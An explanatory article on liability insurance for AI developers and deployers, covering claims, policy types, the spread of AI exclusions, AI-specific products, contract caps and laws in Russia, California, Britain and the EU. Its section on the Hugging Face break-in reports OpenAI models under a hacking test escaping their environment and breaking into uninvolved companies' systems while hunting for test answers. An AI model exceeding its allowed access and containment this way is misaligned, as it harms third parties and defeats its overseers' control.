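# Insurance requirements for AI developers and deployers

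## How liability insurance works and which AI harms it would have to pay for

Insurance requirements for AI are rules that oblige companies that build or use artificial intelligence to carry liability insurance, which covers harm they may do to other people. Car insurance is the familiar precedent. Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some lawyers, economists and AI researchers want something similar for AI, so that people injured by an AI system can collect money and insurers have a reason to demand safer systems. Critics doubt that insurers can price the risk, or that they would police their customers even if they could price it.

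### One claim, from harm to payment

Suppose a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website. The software company that trained the chatbot and supplies it to shops is the developer. The shop is the deployer because it uses the chatbot in its own business. A customer asks whether a certain paint stripper is safe to use beside a gas heater. The chatbot says yes, and the fire that follows destroys a neighbour's car. The neighbour has never bought anything from either company, and so is a third party, meaning someone harmed by a company with which they have no contract.

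Some months earlier the shop bought a liability policy, in which an insurer promises to pay what the shop legally owes to others it has harmed. During underwriting, the insurer asked what the shop sold, how it used the chatbot and whether anyone had sued it before, then decided whether to cover the shop and on what terms. The shop pays a premium of $2,000 a year. The policy has a deductible of $1,000, the part of each claim that the shop pays itself, and a limit of $1 million, the most the insurer will pay. Its exclusions, the clauses that list losses the insurer won't pay for, rule out pollution and deliberate damage. If they also ruled out AI, as some insurers' exclusions now do, the shop would have to pay whatever it owed the neighbour itself.

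The neighbour asks the shop for $18,000. The shop passes the letter to its insurer, which hires a lawyer to look for reasons why the shop might not be liable. Perhaps the tin carried a clear warning and the customer ignored it. If a court would accept that defence, the insurer owes the neighbour nothing for the burnt car, because it promised to pay only what the shop legally owes. Arguments about AI insurance often become arguments about AI liability for the same reason, since a liability insurer has nothing to pay where the law makes nobody responsible. In this case the lawyer expects the shop to lose and settles for $15,000. The insurer pays $14,000 and the shop pays the rest.

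Suppose a worse fire destroys the neighbour's house and injures a child, and a court awards $1.4 million. The insurer pays its $1 million limit and the shop owes the other $400,000. If everything the shop owns would sell for $50,000, the family will not receive most of the $400,000. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less. Insurers also buy insurance of their own, known as reinsurance. If a reinsurer had agreed to cover whatever part of a claim exceeds $500,000, it would pay half of the insurer's $1 million.

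The neighbour could also sue the software company. The shop may be unable to recover what it pays from that company, because AI suppliers cap their liability in their contracts. CSIS says these caps push the remaining risk down to deployers, and from deployers to consumers. The cap in the shop's contract binds the shop but not the neighbour, who never signed it.

The shop's liability policy also doesn't cover the shop's own losses. If the chatbot had wiped the shop's order book, nobody would be suing, so the shop would need first-party cover, which pays for damage the policyholder suffers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers and deployers need both kinds. The report is a plan for an AI insurance market by more than thirty contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Its lead author works for a company that sells such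 insurance.

### Paying victims and reducing harm

People who want insurance requirements hope that insurance will both compensate victims and reduce their number, because an insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them until they fix something. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon argued for the second effect before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025, in testimony that CSIS quotes, saying that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes" and "imposes performance standards". But an insurer can achieve one aim without the other. An insurer that charged every shop the same $2,000 and never asked about chatbots would pay the neighbour but prevent no fires. A stricter insurer that turned away every shop with an untested chatbot might prevent some fires, but a shop that carried on without insurance could leave its victims with nothing. So evidence that victims are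 being paid is poor evidence that insurers are preventing accidents, and vice versa.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, as when a shop stops checking its chatbot's answers because its insurer will pay for the mistakes. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from the others. For example, shops that know they have the worst chatbots buy the biggest policies, at a price the insurer set for shops with average chatbots.

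### The harms, from a refund to a catastrophe

Insurers sell different policies for different kinds of legal trouble, and AI losses do not fit neatly into any one of them. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list 55 AI threats and observe that the same loss can count as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or an employment claim, among other things. For example, an invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive may look like theft. The label matters to the person harmed mainly because it determines which policy, if any, covers the loss. Sorting the harms by who suffers and by how much shows more clearly what insurers would be taking on.

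The smallest harms are wrong answers to customers. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's rules did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A big company's deductible is normally many times that amount, so no insurer would have paid any of it.

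A discriminatory hiring tool harms applicants who never became employees or customers of the companies that made or used it. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a suit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which alleged that the company's software had automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age. The case is an imperfect guide to AI because the alleged fault was a programmed age cut-off rather than a pattern that a model had learned from old hiring records. But a rejected applicant's claim would look much the same either way, and a developer that sells one biased tool to many employers could give rise to many such claims.

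AI developers also face claims over deaths. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued its developer, OpenAI. The suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, asked for unspecified damages. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the case could involve ordinary policies: general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, and directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders.

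Trout and colleagues see the shift from refund errors in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 as a sign that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe. That seems right as a description of what people are suing over, but a handful of prominent cases is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs. Lawsuits are certainly becoming more common. According to figures CSIS cites from Testudo Global, which itself sells AI insurance, American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. Growth that large is easier to reach when the starting number is very low, and the figure includes copyright disputes as well as injuries. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest sum mentioned so far, and CSIS reports that the company is paying it from its own balance sheet.

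An AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little or no human supervision, can break into a company that was not using the agent. The best example dates from July 2026 and is associated with a figure of $100 million, which is not a measure of the damage.

No AI system is known to have caused a mass-casualty event. Trout and colleagues have in mind events involving biological or chemical weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or AI that escapes human control. Victims could number in the thousands or far more, nearly all of them third parties. The report's catastrophe scenario involves about $100 billion in direct damage, more than sixty times the Anthropic settlement, and several trillion dollars in lost output if a slowdown follows and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. The $100 billion is an illustration of how a shock might spread, not a forecast, and does not correspond to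 any particular number of deaths.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its systems were under attack from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not yet know whose. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to hack. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

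Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer-facing data that the agents compromised was in five datasets with solutions to hacking challenges, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Still, Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, because staff replaced any system they had doubts about. OpenAI also found that its models had got into four accounts on four other services. None of these sources gives the cost of the repairs.

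Like the neighbour with the burnt car, Hugging Face was a third party. The two companies knew each other, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working together "on this and other topics". But neither company's statement mentions a contract that covered the test, and a legal commentary on Mondaq describes the victim as an "uninvolved third party". Without a contract that settles in advance who pays if something goes wrong, a company has to rely on the general law of liability or on goodwill.

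Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. Constantin (2026) noted in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that neither demand was a lawsuit and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million is therefore a poor guide to what Hugging Face lost. It would also be hard to claim under liability insurance, which covers legal debts and not requests for voluntary contributions.

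Lawyers who have written about the case tend to think OpenAI would be liable if Hugging Face sued. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), expects responsibility to stay with whoever develops, deploys or controls the AI. OpenAI did all three here, so no other company would share the blame for running the test. The commentary on Mondaq says a claim under the main federal anti-hacking statute would be difficult, because the statute requires intent and no human at OpenAI meant to hack anyone. It calls negligence more promising, because OpenAI chose to run the test with safety filters switched off, in an environment that failed to contain the models. No court has yet tested these opinions in a claim by Hugging Face.

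On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. The complaint cites a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Air Canada made a similar argument and lost. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The non-profit is seeking an order against further hacking and no damages, so OpenAI's insurers would have no compensation to pay even if it won completely, though they might have to pay some of OpenAI's legal costs.

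Hugging Face might do better to claim on its own cyber insurance, which can include first-party cover for the policyholder's own losses. An insurer that pays such a claim can usually pursue the wrongdoer for the money afterwards. But Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most cyber policies require an unauthorised human actor, or malicious code that a human attacker deployed. An agent that strays out of a test is not clearly either. Rosanes found no public sign that Hugging Face had made a claim, or that OpenAI's insurers had paid one.

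## What cover AI companies and their customers can buy today

Most companies have never bought a policy written for AI, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Any cover they have comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. During 2026, American insurers got permission to exclude AI from many of those policies, while a few specialists sold policies that explicitly cover it, with limits of up to $50 million. The largest developers face claims far above that and carry much of the risk themselves.

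### Which ordinary policy pays for which loss

A general liability policy pays for bodily injury to other people, damage to their property, and a short list of other wrongs such as defamation. Product liability cover pays when a product that a business has sold hurts someone, for example when faulty software drives a robot mower over a child's foot. American insurers usually sell it as part of the general liability policy.

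Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions cover, pays when a firm's bad work costs a client money, for example when an accountant passes on a tax rule that a chatbot invented. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports a comment by Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, that such a policy might also pay for some wrong answers from a company's own chatbot.

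Cyber insurance pays for hacks and leaks of personal data. Coalition studied nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that 5 percent of the website privacy claims, ten at most, involved chatbots. The plaintiffs said the chatbot's supplier had intercepted their conversations without consent.

Employment practices insurance pays for claims by staff and job applicants, such as the people iTutorGroup's software rejected because of their age. *California’s new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026) reports that California's new limits on automated employment decisions have made insurers more interested in vendor contracts, human oversight and possible exclusions. Directors' and officers' insurance might pay if investors sued a company's leaders for exaggerating what its AI could do. However, Leung and colleagues point out that these policies exclude deliberate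 falsehoods, which makes them less useful in such suits.

Some losses do not fit clearly under any one policy. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, asked in Andrews's article whether an injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber cover. Cover for theft by deepfake is also uncertain. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after fraudsters used AI to imitate its executives on video. A business normally needs crime insurance for stolen money, but some crime policies require a "direct" communication, and Leung and colleagues report that it is unclear whether AI-generated content counts as one.

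The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a table in October 2025 that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy. CSIS counts 13 of the 112 combinations marked "Available", 9 marked "Limited" and 90 marked "Excluded". General and product liability policies cover injury and physical damage, cyber policies cover privacy breaches, and employment practices policies cover discrimination by hiring tools. Patent claims need a specialist policy, and some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight types.

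The table is weak evidence for CSIS's claim that insurers are retreating from AI, because most policies exclude most kinds of loss whether or not AI is involved. A cyber policy, for example, normally won't pay for a broken leg, because general liability insurance does. A business that owns several of the eight policies therefore has better cover than "80 percent excluded" suggests. The table also came out before the standard American AI exclusion took effect.

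Leung and colleagues reached a much more favourable figure in May 2026. Three people compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly insurers' public statements. They found a stated or implied position in 461 of the 1,430 pairs, and 53 percent of those positions were offers of cover. But 14 of the 26 items were products that insurers had designed or adapted for AI, so the sample was biased towards cover. They also counted an advertisement that mentions hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) as cover for them. Leung and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound.

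### Silent cover and the new exclusions

An insurer provides silent cover when its policy neither names nor excludes AI and its price doesn't account for AI losses. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that these losses went into ordinary policies "because nothing in those policies said otherwise". Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, and CSIS gives their figure as more than 90 percent. Trout's company sells the alternative, cover that names AI, but others in the trade say much the same. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

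Neither a business nor its insurer knows beforehand whether silent cover will apply to a loss, though the business may be happy with it if the insurer pays. Insurers also can't see how much AI risk they have taken on, or learn much from claims scattered across half a dozen kinds of policy. They had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused losses under policies written without cyberattacks in mind, the London insurance market Lloyd's required insurers to state by 2020 whether their property policies covered such losses.

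Most large American insurers have started by preparing to exclude AI risks from their cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) analysed them alongside new exclusions for assault and human trafficking from the same filing.

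The broadest of the three, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A second form removes only the last of these, and a third applies to the separate cover for products and completed work. If the hardware shop's insurer had attached CG 40 47, it could have refused to pay for the neighbour's car, because the fire followed from a chatbot's answer. If it had attached only the second form, it would still have had to pay for the car, but could have refused a claim from a customer whom the chatbot falsely called a thief.

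All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses". Verisk based the definition on existing government ones, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, the American association of independent insurance agents. The wording leaves some cases unclear. Lyons imagines an AI camera on a production line that passes thousands of defective parts, where it is uncertain whether "pass" counts as a response. It is also unclear whether an injury arose out of generative AI if an employee used ChatGPT to draft the instructions for a ladder and a customer who followed them fell off. Leung and colleagues counted only three of their 55 threats as clearly excluded by ISO's wording, but they expect it to exclude more in practice.

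The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with proposed wording, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services "incorporating" it. Leung and colleagues counted 39 of their 55 threats as excluded by one Berkley form. Under such wording, a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved. A claimant who hopes to be paid by the insurer would therefore do better not to mention AI.

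An insurer can also cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small part of the policy's overall limit. A business with a $5 million cyber policy might have only $250,000 of cover for AI losses. CSIS treats these lower caps as the second part of insurers' retreat from covering AI.

On 10 July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. The existing definition arguably covers many agents already, because they also create content and responses. Trout and colleagues object that this definition groups systems that only answer questions with systems that also take actions. A separate form would let an insurer keep covering a shop's chatbot while excluding an agent that places the shop's orders. The draft wording does not appear to be public yet.

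### How far the exclusions have spread

By April 2026, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the AI exclusions requested by large insurers' subsidiaries, according to The Information. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026, according to CSIS. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a much lower approval rate, just over 41 percent, from a presentation by the filing-data company Insuraviews, which put outright refusals below 1 percent. Both approval rates could be right if many of the filings Insuraviews counted were still awaiting a decision.

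*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force. This figure does not measure how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer that files one form in 30 states may produce 30 records, and an insurer with permission to use a form does not have to use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

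Nobody seems to know how many policies now carry an exclusion, which is the more important number. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, said that ISO's forms had set off an "AI exclusion boom" and that the forms' use would stay unclear until businesses started renewing their policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, was having more conversations with insurers about them but said that any new exclusion attracts interest, according to Carrier Management (2026).

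By the autumn the trade press was telling brokers to check their clients' policies. In October, Recamara (2026) reported brokers' warnings in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. In November, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked theirs. Kenneally said the same month that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. In December, Lyons expected a new generation of disputes over what the exclusions mean. None of these reports includes a count of exclusions, and several of the people giving warnings have something to sell, but they agree that exclusions are spreading.

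John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, argued against broad AI exclusions on an earnings call on 15 October, saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI is a new form of an old risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. Marsh has an interest here, because brokers earn their living by finding cover for businesses, but Studer's argument is a good one. If a wall falls down because a tired worker misread a schedule that a builder had drafted with AI, an insurer with a broad exclusion has a reason to contest a claim it would previously have paid.

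Trout and colleagues call exclusions a healthy correction, because insurers stop providing cover they never priced and customers at least learn that they aren't covered. But customers learn this only if they read their policies. They also need replacement cover, and Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed by the state to sell it) replaces what they lost. Leung and colleagues note that several AI policies come from the less regulated "surplus lines" market, where a policyholder may have less protection if the insurer fails.

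### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses and states when the insurer will pay for them. Several of its best-known sellers, including Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are agencies that design and sell the policies, while insurers pay the claims. Lloyd's insurers back the policies sold by Armilla and Testudo. The table draws on CSIS and on Leung and colleagues, and a dash means that neither source gives a limit.

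| Seller | What makes the policy pay | Intended buyer | Highest limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | The AI performs worse than an agreed measure, such as an error rate | Developers that guarantee performance to their customers | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla (since April 2025) | Hallucinations, other inaccuracies, underperformance, breaches of regulation | Businesses that sell or use AI | $25 million |
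| Testudo (since January 2026) | A lawsuit over generative AI, if it arrives while the policy runs | Medium and large deployers | – |
| AIUC (since July 2025) | Failures of an AI agent, including hallucinations, data leaks and copyright infringement | Companies that sell or run AI agents | $50 million |
| CFC (since June 2026) | Varies, because CFC added AI wording to seven existing products | CFC's ordinary business customers | – |
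| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Cyber customers that develop or deploy their own generative AI models | – |

The two products that differ most are aiSure and Testudo's policy. Suppose the hardware shop belongs to a national chain whose chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month. The developer guarantees that at least 98 percent of the answers will be right and promises the chain $10 for every wrong answer beyond the permitted 2,000. After an update, 5,000 answers in one month are wrong. One of them tells a building firm that it qualifies for a discount on a large order of timber. The firm bids for a job on that basis, wins it, loses $300,000 and sues the chain.

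If the developer has bought aiSure, it owes the chain $30,000 for the 3,000 wrong answers beyond the number allowed by its guarantee, and Munich Re covers that sum. Nobody has to sue or prove that any particular answer did harm. But the building firm gets nothing, because it was never a party to the guarantee.

If the chain has bought a policy like Testudo's, the 5,000 wrong answers cost the insurer nothing until the lawsuit arrives. The insurer then deals with the claim much as it would under any liability policy. If the court awards the full $300,000 and the deductible is $50,000, the insurer pays $250,000, provided the wording covers this sort of mistake. It would also have to pay if the chatbot had been 99 percent accurate that month and the timber answer had been one of the few bad ones. In that case the guarantee would have paid nothing at all. So a performance guarantee is useful to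 a customer who wants the product to work as promised, but it does little for third parties. (The terms and figures here are invented.)

AXA XL's product does not cover companies that merely use a service such as ChatGPT, so it excludes the hardware shop and most other businesses. CSIS explains that an insurer can check the training data and testing of a model that its customer controls, but not those of a model the customer rents. Small businesses have other options, such as the AI liability cover that HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, launched for them in March 2026.

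The AI insurance products on offer do not closely match the incidents that occur. A companion paper that Leung and colleagues describe compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions move away from a model's training data, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and only three products covered it. The lack of drift incidents probably reflects low publicity more than low frequency, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. The shortage of deepfake cover looks more real. Even Coalition's deepfake cover, announced in December 2025, pays for services such as forensic work and getting the video taken down, while a claim for the stolen money still depends on the wording of a crime policy.

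Trout and colleagues say that the largest deployments will need limits ten or a hundred times higher than today's $50 million. They also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because three companies supply more than 80 percent of the market and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. If insurers took that advice, businesses that bought AI policies would not be covered for faults in the model itself. Insurers might also struggle to apply the exclusion because, as Trout and colleagues concede, it is often impossible to tell without proper technical records whether the model or the customer's set-up caused the loss.

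### What the developers carry themselves

OpenAI has cover of "up to $300 million" for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The figure came from people familiar with the policy, not from OpenAI. A bill the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would leave OpenAI owing $1.2 billion even if its insurers paid the full $300 million. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that supply AI models.

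Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for that settlement, according to the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers may have paid some of it.

The filing also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, and it discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. Companies have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of in such a filing, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, one of the largest developers has told its future shareholders not to count on insurance in the worst case.

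OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. Suppose a developer puts $200 million into a captive and a court then orders it to pay $150 million. The captive pays, and the victims benefit because the money was already set aside. But the group is $150 million poorer, just as it would have been without the captive, which is why CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". The loss moves to someone else only if the captive has bought reinsurance.

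### What the contracts leave with the customer

The liability caps in AI suppliers' contracts can be very low. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the problem arose, and CSIS says Anthropic and other suppliers of AI models offer comparable terms. The hardware shop in the earlier example owed an injured family $400,000 above its policy limit. If it paid $3,000 a year for the chatbot under a contract with a similar cap, it could recover at most $3,000 from the supplier, even if the fault lay entirely in the model.

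Large companies can sometimes negotiate, but according to CSIS, they routinely report accepting terms from AI suppliers that they would refuse from anyone else, because only a handful of companies sell the best models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in December 2025 that most businesses face standard clauses of this kind, and that small and medium firms carry liabilities that neither the developer nor the biggest deployers will accept. Suppliers can reasonably argue that they cannot promise to pay for other companies' mistakes when they cannot estimate what their own might cost.

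Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to indemnify business customers, meaning they bear the cost if someone sues the customer for infringing intellectual property. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities with no cap. Leung and colleagues note that the protection depends on the customer keeping to the supplier's terms. It also excludes deaths, injuries, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks and fines, which stay under the 12-month cap. The shop could probably send the bill to its supplier if the chatbot copied a photographer's picture into an advertisement, but it could claim only $3,000 for the fire.

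## What laws and bills require

In most places, the law does not require a software company to buy liability insurance for its chatbot, or a shop to buy it for using one. Where lawmakers do require insurance for AI, they require it for particular uses: self-driving cars, medical software and, in Russia, officially approved experiments. No country appears to require a company to carry insurance simply because it trains a powerful AI model. Lawmakers have focused far more on who should be liable for AI harm than on ensuring that the liable party can pay.

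### Russia's approved experiments

Russia comes closest to a general duty to insure AI. Since 2020, a law on "experimental legal regimes" has let organisations try out new technology without following certain rules, for a fixed time and in a fixed area. One regime covers telemedicine and another covers highly automated vehicles in certain regions. Regimes can also cover fields such as farming, finance, construction, online retail and public services. Federal Law 169-FZ, adopted in July 2024, added the insurance requirement, which became mandatory on 5 January 2025, according to Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025).

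Companies and sole traders that take part in a regime must insure against harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm from AI. A private clinic that tested a diagnostic system under a regime would need cover in case the system missed a patient's tumour, but this law wouldn't require cover if the clinic used the same system outside a regime. The compulsory insurance also wouldn't compensate a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, because the applicant has suffered no injury or damage to property.

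The law sets no minimum amount of cover. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), two scholars at the Russian Academy of Sciences, explain in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence* that each regime's programme, the document containing its rules, determines what counts as an insured event, how much cover is needed and how the insurer pays. They want the statute to set these terms because the insurance is compulsory. The insurance chapter of the Bank of Russia's *Recommended Sample of a Draft Programme for an Experimental Legal Regime* gives no figure and lets drafters cite the relevant rule if they see no need for special terms. A participant could therefore comply with a policy too small to cover one serious injury, unless the programme's drafters required more.

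It is also unclear who needs the policy. Different specialists work on each stage of an AI system's development, and Battakhov and Ovchinnikova argue that Russian law does not make clear which of them is liable for the result. A company can insure its own liability or somebody else's, but the policy pays out only if it covers whoever is found liable. If the clinic insures only itself and a court then holds the developer liable for the missed tumour, the clinic's insurer owes the patient nothing, and the developer may have no policy.

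Another part of the law gives the patient some help. Zuykov's *AI News Digest* (2024), from a Russian intellectual property firm, reports that victims are entitled to compensation even if the participant acted lawfully, so the patient would not have to show that the clinic had broken a rule. The same amendments provide for records of the AI technologies in use and for access to information about who is responsible for harm.

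When an AI system in a regime injures someone or damages property, the regulator must set up a commission, which can include business representatives and outside experts. The commission examines the extent of the harm and any technical failures or development mistakes, then advises on how to prevent a repeat. According to Garant, the authorities can suspend a participant's status in the regime based on the commission's conclusion. Such conclusions would help insurers, who have few AI accidents to learn from, but neither Garant nor Zuykov mentions a duty to publish them.

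Under the central bank's template, participants also tell prospective customers that the regime exists and how its rules differ from the ordinary ones, for example on a website. If the experiment could affect outsiders, the programme must set out how to inform them too, for example with signs at the entrance to the area. The template does not require these notices to name an insurer, so an injured passer-by might know that an experiment was under way but not where to send a claim.

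Russian legislators have not settled who pays for AI harm outside the experiments. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the State Duma, the lower house, adopted a general AI law on 8 July 2026, and describes the law mainly as an incentive to developers. According to an alert from the law firm Pepeliaev Group (2026), the adopted version focuses on large foundation models and drops the first draft's detailed division of liability.

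### Self-driving cars and medical software

California requires a manufacturer of self-driving cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and harm to property before it tests the cars on public roads, and again before it offers them to the public. It can show this with an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't) or proof that it can pay from its own funds, known as self-insurance.

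The rule requires manufacturers to have money available, whether or not it comes from an insurer. A rich manufacturer can comply by insuring itself, without an underwriter examining its cars. The rule therefore does more to compensate victims than to bring in an outside party with a reason to demand safer cars, though California's regulators inspect the manufacturers anyway. The required $5 million may also be too little to compensate a victim. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Bloomberg reported the following May that Cruise had agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise had a wealthy parent company, but a start-up with only the minimum cover might not have been able to pay.

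Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 builds on the motor insurance that drivers already have to buy. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove that the carmaker was careless or the software faulty. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, and it is much better placed than the cyclist to hire engineers and dispute technical questions with a carmaker.

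The Act also covers injuries to the person in the driving seat, which ordinary motor liability insurance would not. An insurer can refuse to pay that person if the accident resulted from software changes the policy forbids, or from a failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Compulsory motor insurance in Britain has no upper limit for injuries and must cover at least £1.2 million of property damage. The insurer's duty applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

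Britain's rule that insurers pay first for car accidents would be hard to copy for chatbots, because it relies on every car on the road already being required to have insurance. If Parliament made insurers pay first for chatbot accidents but let shops use chatbots without insurance, someone whose property was damaged might have no insurer to claim from.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have "sufficient financial coverage" for their potential liability for defective products, in proportion to the risk of the device, its type and the size of the company. This covers some medical AI, because software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device. A company selling AI that looks for cancer in X-rays, for example, has to arrange such coverage. The regulation sets no minimum amount and does not require the coverage to be insurance.

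### Europe's plan for compulsory cover, and what replaced it

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable even if they had done nothing wrong, and would require them to carry insurance. The requirement would have covered both "frontend" operators, who have some control over a system's use and benefit from it, and "backend" operators, who supply data and continuing technical support. These terms correspond roughly to deployers and developers.

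The Parliament also wanted ceilings on compensation. An operator would have paid at most €2 million for deaths and injuries, and at most €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that caused a provable financial loss. Each ceiling would have applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If a system injured ten people at once and each had losses of €500,000, their claims would total €5 million, but they would share €2 million and receive €200,000 each.

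Ceilings like these make a risk easier to insure because they limit what the insurer could have to pay for one accident. But victims bear any losses above the ceiling, and those losses are greatest in the biggest accidents. With a €2 million ceiling, the scheme would have suited a delivery robot much better than an AI system that could hurt thousands of people.

The Commission chose a weaker approach. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept the usual requirement to prove fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The proposal contained no duty to insure, but the Commission would have reviewed compulsory insurance and liability without fault five years after the new rules began to apply. In February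 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

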